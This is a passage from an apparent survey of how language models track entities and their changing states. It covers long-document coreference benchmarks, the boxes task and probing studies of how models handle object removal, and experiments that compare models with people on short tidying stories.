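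### Entities that last for thousands of words

Long documents don't necessarily test long-distance coreference. In the Ancient Greek collection, documents average about 3,400 words, but the annotators linked mentions only within windows of 13 sentences. Novák and colleagues therefore measure an entity's range, the number of words between the heads of its first and last mentions. If a text first mentions a school nurse at word 50 and last mentions her at word 2,050, her range is 2,000 words.

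They summarize each dataset by its 95th percentile, the range that only 5% of entities exceed. That range is 290 words for the Ancient Greek collection and 899 for GUM, the source of DiscoTrack's salience questions. It is 8,708 words for a set of Dutch novel excerpts and 11,583 for a set of French ones, whose texts average roughly 10,000 words.

The organisers then scored each test document separately, ordered the documents by how many words their entities spanned, and tracked how the average score changed. CorPipe and LatticeNLP held up on the documents with the longest-lasting entities, while the other systems got noticeably worse. The sharpest contrast was between the two best language-model entries, LatticeNLP and UWB. They performed about equally on documents with spans of 1,000 to 2,000 words, but UWB's score fell by roughly 15 points on the documents with the longest spans.

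Both systems use the same main model, so the cause is probably how they process the text. UWB handled most datasets in one pass, but to reduce computation it moved an overlapping window through the text on four of them, including the French and Dutch novels, where it scored 60.5 and 66.1. It scored higher on two English literary collections that it processed in one pass, with 80.2 on fantasy stories and 84.6 on LitBank. But those texts are also shorter, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the window from that of length.

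LatticeNLP also divides texts into pieces, with only six sentences in each request, so dividing a text doesn't have to make a system fail. Success depends on how well the system carries its record of entities from one piece to the next.

A system's CoNLL score can stay stable even when the system fails to link distant mentions. The table compares the ranges in the systems' output with those in the gold annotation of the test documents.

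| | French novels, CoNLL score | French novels, 95th-percentile range | Dutch novels, CoNLL score | Dutch novels, 95th-percentile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold annotation | – | 4,435 words | – | 4,183 words |
| CorPipeEnsemble | 82.5 | 1,474 | 74.7 | 451 |
| LLM-LatticeNLP | 80.2 | 2,246 | 77.4 | 502 |
| LLM-UWB | 60.5 | 9,370 | 66.1 | 476 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.7 | 3,575 | 39.3 | 5,798 |

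The two systems whose scores stayed high produced entities with much shorter ranges than the real ones. They scored well because they kept the main characters together. The largest entity in the French test documents has 934 mentions, nearly a fifth of all the mentions of repeated entities, and CorPipeEnsemble's largest has 920. The shortfall in range must come mostly from less prominent entities, such as a house or a cousin that disappears and returns chapters later. The systems probably treated many of these as new entities when they returned.

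UWB made the opposite mistake in French, where its ranges are twice as long as they should be, presumably because it joined mentions of different entities. Haiku's ranges are the closest to the gold figures in both languages, but its scores are the lowest in the table. In Dutch it produced only 1,500 mentions of repeated entities, compared with 3,632 in the gold annotation. An entity's range depends only on its first and last mentions, so a system can get the range right and still miss most of the mentions in between.

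A score for long-lasting entities alone would reveal such failures. Novák and colleagues tried to build one but gave up because any cut-off produced unfair results. Suppose the score covered only entities with a range of at least 1,500 words, and the gold annotation had one with a range of 1,520. A system that found every mention except the last might produce an entity with a range of 1,490. That entity would fall below the cut-off, and the system would score as if it had missed the entity completely.

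Selecting entities by their gold range and measuring only recall would avoid this problem, but it would reward a system that linked all mentions into one entity. The document-by-document analysis is a compromise. Documents with long-lasting entities also contain many short-lived ones, which affect the score, and they differ from other documents in language, genre and annotation rules.

### Whole books

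Excerpts of 10,000 words are still much shorter than novels. Antoine Bourgois, who built LatticeNLP, had already worked on complete French novels with Thierry Poibeau in *The Elephant in the Coreference Room* (2025). For English, *BookCoref* (Martinelli, Bonomo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark made from whole books. Three of the books, *Animal Farm*, *Siddhartha* and *Pride and Prejudice*, are annotated by hand, and another 50 are annotated automatically for training.

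BookCoref covers only characters, which makes the annotation manageable. Three experts still needed about 120 hours, partly to annotate *Siddhartha* and *Pride and Prejudice* from scratch. The three books average about 76,000 tokens, and each character is mentioned 359 times on average. Two mentions of the same character are on average 34,880 tokens apart, compared with 140 in OntoNotes. Annotators agreed closely, with a MUC score of 96.1, but Martinelli and colleagues measured agreement on only 2,000 words, so the score doesn't show that annotators would stay consistent over a whole novel.

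The automatic annotation starts from a list of each book's characters and has four steps:

1. A program links names and descriptions, such as "Miss Bingley", to characters on the list.
2. A small language model, Qwen2 7B, checks each link against the surrounding 400 words and removes those it judges wrong.
3. A coreference system called Maverick adds pronouns and other missing mentions, working through the book in windows of 1,500 words.
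4. The system repeats the process on groups of ten windows, to catch mentions of characters whom no name identifies within a single window.

On the three hand-annotated books, this procedure reached a CoNLL score of 80.5. The best existing system, Longdoc, scored 46.6, and training it on the 50 automatically annotated books raised its score to 67.0. The procedure's advantage comes partly from starting with a list of the book's characters, whereas Longdoc has to identify them itself.

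Martinelli and colleagues then tested three trained systems in three ways. In the first, the systems read a whole book, and the scorer compared their groups with the gold groups for the whole book. In the second, they also read the whole book, but the scorer checked their output separately in each 1,500-token window. In the third, they read each window as an independent text.

| System, after training | Read whole, scored whole | Read whole, scored by window | Read and scored by window |
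|---|---|---|---|
| Longdoc | 67.0 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| Maverick, adapted for long texts | 61.0 | 73.4 | 82.2 |
| Dual cache | 52.5 | 75.2 | 77.3 |

(The three component scores printed for Longdoc in the middle column average 72.8, so one of the figures must be a misprint.)

Longdoc linked mentions within a window almost as well when it read the whole book as when it read only that window. Nearly all of its ten-point loss, and most of Dual cache's 25-point loss, appears only when the scorer also checks links between windows. Maverick, however, also lost about nine points on links within a window when it read the whole book.

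Martinelli and colleagues see the higher window scores as a sign that the standard measures are biased against output for whole books. The scores could also be higher because they leave out the errors that a book-length test is meant to find. If a system treats the Darcy of chapter 3 and the Darcy of chapter 40 as two people, scoring by window will miss the error, because no window contains both. Martinelli and colleagues accept this explanation for Dual cache, which they describe as accurate locally but inconsistent over the whole book.

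On whole books, the three components of the CoNLL score differ widely. The adapted Maverick's output had a MUC score of 94.3, a B-cubed score of 55.3 and a CEAF-e score of 33.4. Suppose a book mentions a single character 360 times and a system splits these mentions into two equal groups. The system has lost one link out of 359, so its MUC score is 0.999. B-cubed gives 0.67, because each mention is grouped with only half of the character's mentions. CEAF-e gives 0.44, because only one of the two groups can match the character and the other counts as a character who isn't in the book. The average, 0.70, doesn't show how much the three scores differ. The split is a serious error for a reader who wants to follow one character through a novel, but it barely lowers the MUC score.

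Martinelli and colleagues did not test any large language models. They had a single graphics card, and the usual method, in which a model rewrites the whole text with tags, would have needed room for more than 300,000 tokens for the longest of the three books. With DiscoTrack's questions, a model could read *Pride and Prejudice* and reply with one name or number, without rewriting it. But the result would be hard to interpret, because a model might name Elizabeth Bennet as the most-mentioned character without reading the book. Martinelli and colleagues acknowledge that less famous books would make a better test.

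Two newer collections offer more fiction, but with shorter distances between linked mentions. For *GOLEMcoref*, van Cranenburgh, Yang and colleagues (2026) annotated the characters in complete stories of 500 to 17,000 words in seven languages. They found that training one system on all seven worked much better than training a separate system for each. *NovelCR* (Tong and Wang, 2025) contains about 459,000 mentions in English and Chinese, and more than 80% of its linked pairs span at least three sentences. Tong and Wang report a large gap between the best systems and people on this data.

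## Following objects as they move: the boxes task

A system can link every mention in a text correctly and still lose track of where things are. For example:

> Mary put her phone in her coat. Jamie carried the coat to the office.

A system can get a perfect coreference score by linking the two mentions of the coat and linking "her" to Mary. But the phone is now in the office too, and the sentence describing the move doesn't mention it. A reader has to update the phone's entity state (here, its location) because the coat moved.

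Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, use a recipe to distinguish coreference from entity tracking. The cook mixes eggs, sugar and flour in a bowl to make "a light batter", and the next sentence mentions "the final batter". Coreference is linking the two phrases, while entity tracking is knowing that the eggs are now in the bowl, mixed with everything else. They test entity tracking with a text that describes objects being moved between seven numbered boxes. Drożdż and Heilbron call this boxes task the most influential earlier test of the ability.

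### Beakers that mostly stayed the same

The boxes task was a response to *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021). Li and colleagues gave two language models, BART and T5, descriptions of seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to drain, mix or pour. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a particular fact from a model's internal activity, to identify what each beaker contained. It was correct for 75.0% of the beakers with BART and 75.5% with T5. Li and colleagues concluded that the models represent how a situation changes as a text goes on.

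But Li and colleagues themselves reported that a system that always guessed "no change" would have been right for 62.7% of the beakers, because each instruction affects at most two of the seven. Kim and Schuster pointed out that beakers that end up empty are also easy. "Drain the fourth beaker" leaves that beaker empty whatever it held before, so a reader needs only that sentence to know its state.

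The two groups together made up 87.6% of the test. The probe was right on 86.8% of these easy cases and on only 3.1% of the rest, where the answer depends on both the starting contents and the later instructions. Kim and Schuster argue that a score of about 75% was no evidence that the models could track anything. They leave open the possibility that the models could, since the fault could lie in the experiment.

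### What a boxes item looks like

Here is an item in the format of the boxes task, shortened to four operations. The original texts have up to 12.

> Box 0 contains the apple, Box 1 contains the peach and the key, Box 2 contains the clock, Box 3 contains the book, Box 4 contains the brain and the bell, Box 5 contains the rock, Box 6 contains the pin. Move the book from Box 3 to Box 1. Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the watch into Box 5. Move the clock from Box 2 to Box 0. Box 1 contains ...

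Box 1 starts with the peach and the key. The first operation adds the book, the second takes the peach away, and the other two don't involve Box 1. The correct answer is therefore the key and the book. A model has to name both and nothing else, in either order.

The table shows the correct answer for each of the seven boxes and whether two shortcuts would find it. One shortcut copies the box's contents from the opening description. The other lists every object that the text mentions together with the box.

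| Box | Correct answer | Operations on the box | Copying the opening | Listing every object mentioned with the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | apple, clock | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | key, book | 2 | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | nothing | 1 | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | nothing | 1 | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | brain, bell | 0 | right | right |
| 5 | rock, watch | 1 | wrong | right |
| 6 | pin | 0 | right | right |

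Copying the opening description always gives the right answer for boxes that no operation touches, so questions about those boxes test only copying. Kim and Schuster therefore report accuracy separately for each number of operations on the box. They also separate out boxes that operations changed but that end with their original contents, for example because an object went in and came out again, since copying gives the right answer there too.

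A follow-up study, *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024), reports that Meta's Llama 7B scored 28.7% on the whole test, with 97.9% on boxes that no operation had affected and 4.3% on the others. Those figures imply that about a quarter of the questions test only copying, and that nearly all of Llama's score came from them.

Several other design choices keep models from using shortcuts. The test places ordinary objects in boxes at random, so a model can't rely on knowing where such things usually go. No operation empties a whole box in one step, because that would make everything before it irrelevant, as "drain" did in the beakers test. Kim and Schuster also compare models with a strong baseline, which picks up to three objects at random from those that appear in the same clauses as the box.

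### Code and tracking: the results of 2023 and 2024

Of the four main models in the 2023 study, only text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, consistently beat that baseline on boxes whose contents had changed. After seven operations on a box, it still gave the exact contents more than 25% of the time. An earlier GPT-3 model and two sizes of Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description.

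Kim and Schuster then compared six GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The GPT-3.5 models, including one not trained on human feedback, all did better than the GPT-3 models. OpenAI had trained the GPT-3.5 models on large amounts of program code, and Kim and Schuster suggested that code teaches tracking because a program keeps changing the values of its variables. But OpenAI had published little about how it trained these models, so other differences could have been responsible.

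The 2024 study tested the idea by comparing models with versions of them trained further on code. The extra training clearly helped Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and DeepSeek at 7 billion. It barely helped Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters or Google's Gemma at 8 billion. Additional training on mathematics did not consistently help. The best model, Code Llama 70B with further training to follow instructions, got 64.9% of the questions right on boxes with at least one operation.

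These pairs are better evidence than the GPT comparison, but they don't separate the effect of code from the effect of additional training. That would require comparing each code model with a copy of its base model trained on the same amount of additional ordinary text. Drożdż and Heilbron also found that models with fewer than a billion parameters can follow objects through ordinary stories, so part of the advantage of code training may be specific to the abstract format of the boxes task.

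Fine-tuning a small T5 model on boxes items made it nearly perfect on new items of the same kind. When Kim and Schuster limited the training texts to two operations, the model still got more than 45% right on longer sequences. It did much worse when the test items used different wording, which suggests that it had partly learned the format.

### Gathering the answer when the question comes

A model could answer the question about Box 1 in two ways. It could keep a record of all seven boxes and revise it after every operation, as the hearer in Kamp's theory revises a list of conditions. Or it could wait until the question names a box and then collect the information about that box from the text.

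Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for evidence of each method. They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B and repeated several tests on Llama-3.1-70B. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, which each layer of the model then revises in turn. Tang and colleagues trained probes on those numbers at the last word before the answer, the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the".

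To look for a complete record, they trained a probe for each of the test's 100 objects to predict which box held it, or "not present". For objects that the text mentioned, these probes stayed below 0.3 accuracy at every layer, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. Other probes only had to predict whether an object was in the box that the question named. Their accuracy approached 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, the results are about 0.2 for the complete record and 0.8 for the queried box.

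Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant parts of the text in parallel once it knows which box the question is about. If it instead worked through the operations in order after reading the question, using one layer for each step, probes should find the box's earlier states in earlier layers than its final state. The researchers found no such order.

The weak point of this evidence is that CodeLlama-13B was bad at the task. With no worked examples, as in the probing experiments, it gave the exact contents for only 5.1% of boxes with one operation, or 12.6% excluding empty boxes. A model that gets most answers wrong is unlikely to have a good record of the boxes. Llama-3.1-70B is a better subject because it scored 28.8% on the same items, and 91.3% with two examples in its prompt. Probes of this model also failed to find a complete record, but Tang and colleagues ran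 them without examples in the prompt.

### A removal tag that ignores the box

To see how the gathering works, Tang and colleagues copied parts of the model's internal activity from one text into its processing of another and checked which parts changed the answer. For "put" operations, the copied activity carried an object's position in the text rather than its name. A later step finds the object at that position and copies its name into the answer. The model uses much the same method for the opening description. Researchers call the link between an object and its box "binding".

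Removal is harder to study because the model succeeds by leaving a word out. Tang and colleagues compared the score the model gave each possible next word with and without a "remove" sentence in the text. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but it raised the removed object's score the least, so that object fell behind the others. This happened even when the sentence described removing the object from a box the question wasn't about.

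Tang and colleagues suspected that the model marks a removed object with a kind of tag. Probes of the activity at either the object's name or the box number could detect whether the object had been removed. They then erased that information at each place separately. Erasing it at the object's name made the model include the removed object in its answer again, but erasing it at the box number did not.

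The tag that affects the answer therefore belongs to the object alone. When the jar is removed from Box 2, the model suppresses the word "jar" everywhere. The activity at the box number contains more specific information, but that information fades as the text gets longer, and the model doesn't appear to use it.

This crude method always gives the right result in the original items because each object exists only once, so an object that leaves its box has left the whole scene. "Move" operations work the same way, with a removal tag on the object and a link to its new box.

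### Three tests that the tag predicts a model will fail

If the tag ignores the box, a model should make mistakes whenever an object leaves one place but exists in another. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 items for each of three such situations:

- **Nothing to remove.** The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- **Two objects with the same name.** There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text removes the pill from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain a pill.
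- **An object that comes back.** The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach.

The table's first results column shows how often the model wrongly left the object out. Recall and precision cover all the objects in the queried box. The last column shows how often erasing the tag brought the missing object back.

| Test | Model | Object wrongly left out | Recall | Precision | Restored by erasing the tag |
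|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to remove | CodeLlama-13B | 84% | 0.50 | 0.61 | 66% |
| Nothing to remove | Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 59% |
| Same name | CodeLlama-13B | 56% | 0.69 | 0.85 | 73% |
| Same name | Llama-3.1-70B | 27% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 74% |
| Object comes back | CodeLlama-13B | 62% | 0.61 | 0.85 | 24% |
| Object comes back | Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 50% |

The same-name test is the clearest, because the text leaves no doubt about which pill has gone. Items with nothing to remove are less clear, because they contain an impossible instruction. A cooperative reader might assume that the writer meant Box 3 and take the hat out, a repair of the kind Heim called accommodation. Some of the 84% and 49% could therefore come from a reasonable reading of a faulty text.

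Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed the test with the returning object, so the larger model must have some way of letting a later "put" override an earlier removal. Its 50% in the last column means little, because it is based on 1% of 300 items, or about three. CodeLlama-13B often failed the test, and erasing the tag seldom helped. Tang and colleagues think this is because the model also has to get the order of the operations right.

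The restoration figures are somewhat inflated because each comes from the single layer that worked best. Even so, erasing one small piece of information fixed most of the failures on the other two tests, which is strong evidence that the tag caused them. The original items could not have revealed these failures, because a model could score 100% on them and still treat removing one pill from one box as removing every pill in the room.

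### When the text doesn't name what moves

Meta released CodeLlama in 2023 and Llama 3.1 in 2024, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how current models would do on these tests. The original boxes task is probably also too easy for current models, for a reason unrelated to tags. In its basic form, the last sentence that names an object is enough to tell where the object is. In the item above, the last sentence that names the clock moves it to Box 0, so what happened to it earlier doesn't matter.

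A sentence can also move things without naming them. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, by Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), gives an example in which Box A holds an apple and Box B is empty. The text moves the contents of A to B, puts a book into A, and then moves the contents of B to A. Box A now holds the apple and the book. The text names the apple only once, so a reader can find it only by tracking the moves between boxes.

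In 2023, Kim and Schuster included a variant of the task with "move the contents" operations. The accuracy of text-davinci-003 fell quickly towards the baseline as the number of operations grew. A T5 model fine-tuned on this variant made nearly all its mistakes on the "move the contents" operations. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming every object, as their own texts do, gives a model less reason to update a record as it reads.

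Fagnou and colleagues also prove that a standard model needs a minimum number of layers. Each layer can connect a state only with the ones it directly depends on, but the connections combine, so every additional layer doubles the distance the model can cover. Following *n* chained changes takes at least log₂(*n* + 1) layers, or 3 for 7 changes and 4 for 15. In an experiment with chains of 15 links, models with one, two and three layers scored 49.9%, 77.6% and 90.9%, and perfect accuracy took four or five layers.

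The limit applies when a model answers in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps. It also rises so slowly that a model with dozens of layers has enough of them for very long chains, so the limit can't be what stops such a model. Its training may not have taught it to use its layers this way.

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested 33 models on a task of this kind. Four objects start in four places, and the text lists a series of swaps such as "Swap the objects in B and C." The model must then say where one of the objects is, and the correct answer depends on the whole series. The table shows how many swaps each model could follow while still being right more often than not.

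| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 131 | at least 328 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | at least 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | at least 700 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | about 300 (very uncertain) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | no reasoning mode |

With reasoning, a model writes out its working before it answers, so it can note the position of each object after every swap. Of 13 models that Dai and Fan ran with and without reasoning, 12 could follow more swaps with it, typically 4.6 times as many. Several results are minimums because the models reached their output limit before they started to fail.

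The models could still read the text when they lost track of the objects. At and beyond their limits, they correctly reported which places the last swap involved in 89% of cases, and they correctly answered the same kind of question in 96% of cases when the prompt stated where everything was. But beyond their limits, they located the object correctly only 20% of the time. Guessing between the two places in the last swap would have been right half the time, because the question is always about an object that the last swap moved.

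The newest models also have limits on very long inputs. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which sorts state changes into four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a value never changes after the text first gives it. At the second, the text states a new value outright. The third level has changes that depend on the current value, such as "add 5", and the fourth has swaps between two variables.

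Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna all did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder ones, they fell to chance once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Most operations in the original boxes task resemble the second level because they state the object's new place outright, which is another reason to expect current models to do well on that task. A story of ordinary length contains far fewer changes than these inputs, so the failures matter more for computer code or long logs than for discourse.

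Neither StateBench nor Dai and Fan's task includes two objects with the same name or an object that leaves and returns, so these results don't show whether newer models still remove objects from every box at once. Running Tang and colleagues' 900 items on a current model, with and without reasoning, would be an easy way to find out.

### Whether gathering counts as tracking

One could question whether a model has tracked anything if it gives the right answer without keeping a running record. Kim and Schuster's test suggests that it has, because they score only the answer. They also point out that few people could remember the contents of seven boxes through 12 operations, though they themselves had no trouble when they could look back at the text. Most teachers would accept an answer from someone who reread the page to find out what happened to Box 1, which is roughly the process Tang and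 colleagues describe.

The results for Llama-3.1-70B support this view. Probes found no complete record in that model either, yet it handled returning objects almost perfectly. A model that gathers information late can still answer correctly if it accounts for the order of events and which box each sentence is about. CodeLlama-13B's worst mistakes came from ignoring the box, and a model that kept a running record would have made the same mistakes if it had ignored the box too.

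Tang and colleagues note that keeping a record would give a model immediate access to the state of any box, whereas gathering starts again with each question. A test with a single question can't show this advantage. Gathering also requires the text to be available, so a model can't go back to a sentence that was lost when a program shortened the beginning of a long conversation to save space.

A benchmark of discourse tracking should test whether a model still answers correctly when shortcuts stop working. Passing the original boxes items therefore shows little unless the model also passes the same-name and contents-moving items, which would be strong evidence of tracking however the model works internally.

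A probe can also miss a record that is present in a form it can't decode. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, tried to recover the location of every object after each sentence of the bAbI stories from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B. A simple probe was right 42.0% of the time. Liu then trained a more elaborate program to work out who was holding each object and where each person was. After each sentence, the program predicted what had changed, kept everything else the same, and applied a fixed rule that an object moves with its holder. It located the objects correctly 98.1% of the time.

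When Liu removed the part of the program that carried information forward, accuracy fell to 46.2%. Most likely, the model's activity after each sentence clearly reflects the event in that sentence but not the situation that has built up, and the program did the tracking. A high score from a powerful enough probe is therefore weak evidence that the model keeps a record. However, Liu read the activity at only one layer and at the end of each sentence, so a record could exist elsewhere.

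Dai and Fan found some evidence of such a record in Google's Gemma 4 26B. They gave the model a text with two swaps and replaced its internal activity at the last swap with activity from a different text, leaving the words unchanged. The model's answers then moved towards the other text's outcome in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% after a dummy replacement. The ranges overlap, and the experiment covered one model and very short histories. But the swaps didn't name the objects, so gathering information by name wouldn't help, and models may keep a partial record when the text gives them no easier way. With reasoning switched on, Gemma went back over the written swaps and recovered the correct answer in 38 of 39 cases.

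## Comparing models and people on short stories

Drożdż and Heilbron tested people on short stories about someone tidying a room. Kim and Schuster never formally tested a group of people on the boxes task. Drożdż and Heilbron argue that the boxes task is closer to a reasoning puzzle than to ordinary reading, and that most people would need extra time and a pen and paper to solve it.

A program builds each story from a template by filling in a name, some small objects such as a key or a letter, and up to four containers (a box, a bag, a basket and a drawer). This story follows the pattern of the fourth of their five levels of complexity:

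> Mary began tidying her desk. She put a pen in the box. Then she saw a coin in the drawer. She moved the coin to the basket, where she found a wallet. She put the wallet in the box. She looked out of the window.

The question might be "The coin is in the ...", and the answer is "basket". At level 1, one object goes into one container, and at level 2 it then moves to another. Level 3 has two objects and three containers, level 4 has three of each, and level 5 has four of each. People read only levels 1 to 4 because level 4 was already hard in a pilot study.

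### Open answers and probability comparisons

Drożdż and Heilbron used two formats. In the open format, the person or model had to name the container. In the other, people chose between two options, while a program compared the probabilities that a model gave to two endings of the story. In one ending, for example, Mary might take the coin out of the basket and put it in the drawer, and in the other she might take it out of the drawer and put it in the bag. The model is right if it gives the first ending a higher probability.

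The reason for using both comes from *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024). Developmental psychologists have long known that a child can fail a test because of something unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, babies of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the name.

Something similar can happen with models. Suppose a model is asked where the coin is and gives "room" a probability of 30%, "basket" 10% and "drawer" 5%. Its open answer will probably be wrong, but it gives the right container, the basket, a higher probability than the drawer, and only comparing those two probabilities shows this.

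Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on analogies, trick questions, word prediction and grammar. The less demanding format usually gave higher scores. The gap tended to shrink as models grew, and this trend was significant for every ability except trick questions. But for the Pythia models, the gap hardly changed with size on some of the tests.

A comparison also requires less of a model, which only has to prefer the right answer to one particular wrong answer, so the score depends on which wrong answer the researchers choose. Hu and Frank acknowledge that West and colleagues found the opposite, with models doing better on open answers than on choices, and suggest that deliberately difficult wrong options may explain this.

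### How people did

Each of the 48 participants answered 18 questions in each format. They also read ten stories of a different kind, with questions about other details, so that they wouldn't look only for containers.

On open answers, people averaged 75.3%, falling from 87.2% at level 1 to 65.0% at level 4. On the two-way choice, they averaged 79.3%, falling from 89.0% to 76.0%. Across both formats, the odds of a correct answer fell by about 32% with each extra level.

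People might do worse on complex stories only because they forget what came early in a longer text. To check, Drożdż and Heilbron varied which object they asked about. An object's position had no significant effect (p = 0.10), and the decline with complexity remained after they controlled for position. They conclude that people are limited by the number of things to track, not by length. The evidence about length is weak, because more complex stories were always longer, and asking about a different object doesn't change a story's length. Padding the simple stories with irrelevant sentences would have tested the effect of length directly.

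The control for recency also has a gap. In all six level 4 stories printed in the paper's appendix, the third object goes into the same container as the first, as Mary's wallet does with her pen. The last container named is therefore the right answer for the first object as well as the third.

| Level | Object in the question | Questions per person | Last container named is right |
|---|---|---|---|
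| 1 | The only one | 8 | Yes |
| 2 | The only one | 8 | Yes |
| 3 | First | 4 | No |
| 3 | Second | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | First | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | Second | 4 | No |
| 4 | Third | 4 | Yes |

If the printed stories are typical, a person who remembered only the last container would get 28 of the 36 questions right, or 78%, which is about what people scored. They can't all have done this, since they would then have had perfect scores at levels 1 and 2, but their average doesn't show that they were tracking anything. The questions about the second object at level 4 would be a much better test than the average. The same shortcut would get only about 55% on the models' questions, which include level 5 and give every row equal weight.

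### How models did

The smaller models came from Pythia and OLMo 2, two families with published training data. Each model answered 550 questions in each format. The table gives the main scores. "Base" models are trained only to predict text, while instruction-tuned models are then trained further to follow requests.

| | Probability comparison (people: two-way choice) | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
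| Pythia 70M, base | 53.5% | At or below chance |
| Pythia 12B, base | 89.6% | At or below chance |
| OLMo 2 1B, base | 88.5% | At or below chance |
| OLMo 2 1B, instruction-tuned | 78.0% | 55.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B, instruction-tuned | – | 65.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B, instruction-tuned | – | 93.5% |
| People, levels 1 to 4 | 79.3% | 75.3% |

Pythia improved with each increase in size and, according to Drożdż and Heilbron, reached human level at 410 million parameters. Smaller models, like people, did worse on more complex stories. From the simplest stories to the most complex, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 dropped 18 points and the 13-billion-parameter version dropped 7. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, stayed near 100% at every level of complexity in both formats.

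Larger models didn't always do better. OLMo 2 did about as well with 1 billion parameters as Pythia did with 12 billion, and the 32-billion base version of OLMo 2 did worse than the 13-billion one. Drożdż and Heilbron suspect that changes to the larger OLMo 2 model's training made it worse.

Instruction tuning raised OLMo 2's scores on open answers by up to 52.4 points. It didn't improve scores on the probability comparisons, and it lowered the smallest model's score on them by more than ten points. Instruction tuning most likely taught the models to answer questions but not to follow stories any better.

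The choice of objects made little difference. The stories included unusual but possible objects such as a squid or a kidney, impossible things such as a volcano in a drawer, and invented words. Some of the invented words are close to the originals ("kel" for "key", "bood" for "book"), so a model might treat them as misspellings, but that can't explain the results for volcanoes and silence. The test is good evidence that models weren't guessing from which objects usually go in which containers. It is weaker evidence against shortcuts that depend on the wording of the stories, because the sentence patterns stayed the same.

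### Why 410 million parameters was enough here

Kim and colleagues had found that models needed far more than this to track the contents of the boxes. Drożdż and Heilbron read that study as showing that tracking required 13 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of extra code training, or 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. Both results can be right because the two tests measure different things.

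The boxes task requires listing a box's full contents, while the stories require locating one object. A model that is right about each object 90% of the time will get a box of three completely right only about 73% of the time, even if it never adds a wrong object. The boxes texts also have more containers and many more moves.

The scoring method matters at least as much. The 410-million-parameter figure comes from comparing two endings, which is much easier than producing an answer. On open answers, the 13-billion OLMo 2 model was still below the human average, and only the 32-billion one passed it. The models' average includes level 5, which people didn't face, so a smaller model might pass the human average on matched stories. Even so, the size needed is much closer to the older estimates than to 410 million.

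Formatting errors can explain only part of the difference. Kim and colleagues noticed that small models often broke the required format, so they forced every model's output to follow it. Small models still did badly, which suggests that collecting the full contents of a box was the harder part.

Drożdż and Heilbron point out that the training data of both Pythia and OLMo 2 include some code, so their results on the stories don't show that models can learn to track entities without it. The results show only that a model doesn't need the huge additional amounts of code used in the earlier study.

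### Do models really do better than people?

On these stories, the largest models clearly scored higher. The question is how much of the gap comes from a difference in tracking.

People probably answered from memory, since they read the story on one screen and saw the question afterwards, whereas a model has the full text available when it answers. Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people reread. Oh and Linzen (2026) make a related point about word prediction, attributing models' advantage over people partly to better short-term memory. A person with the story in view could answer nearly all of these questions, so the experiment compares people who read the story carefully once with models that still have the text. This comparison is a reasonable way to study how people normally read, but it can't show that models understand the stories better.

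Time pressure was probably a minor factor. A level 4 story has about 60 words, and 40 seconds is more than enough to read it. Fifteen seconds is also enough to read a short question and type one word, though slower typists may have struggled.

Inattention looks like a more important cause of human errors. At level 1 the story mentions only one container, so one of the two options must be a container the story never mentions. People still got 11% of those questions wrong. If those errors came from guessing, people guessed on about 22% of the questions, since a guess between two options is right half the time. Inattention presumably caused some of the human errors at higher levels too.

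Excluding people who scored below 50% raised the human averages. It left 41 people for open answers and 43 for the choice format, and adding the others back would lower the averages to below 72% and about 76%. In the choice format, someone guessing at random on all 18 questions would still have about a 59% chance of being included.

The mix of questions also favoured people. Levels 1 and 2 made up 16 of each person's 36 questions but only 100 of the 550 that each model answered in each format. This and the exclusions should both have narrowed the models' lead, so neither can explain it.

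The biggest limitation is that the stories require little tracking. At level 1, the answer is in a single sentence. Even at level 5, a model can find the last sentence that names the object and take the last container in it. This rule gives the right answer for all 22 stories in the appendix, including the coin example above. It requires knowing which sentence came last, but not combining several moves. No container moves with something inside it, and no two objects share a name, so a model could score 100% on these stories and still make the mistakes that Tang and colleagues found.

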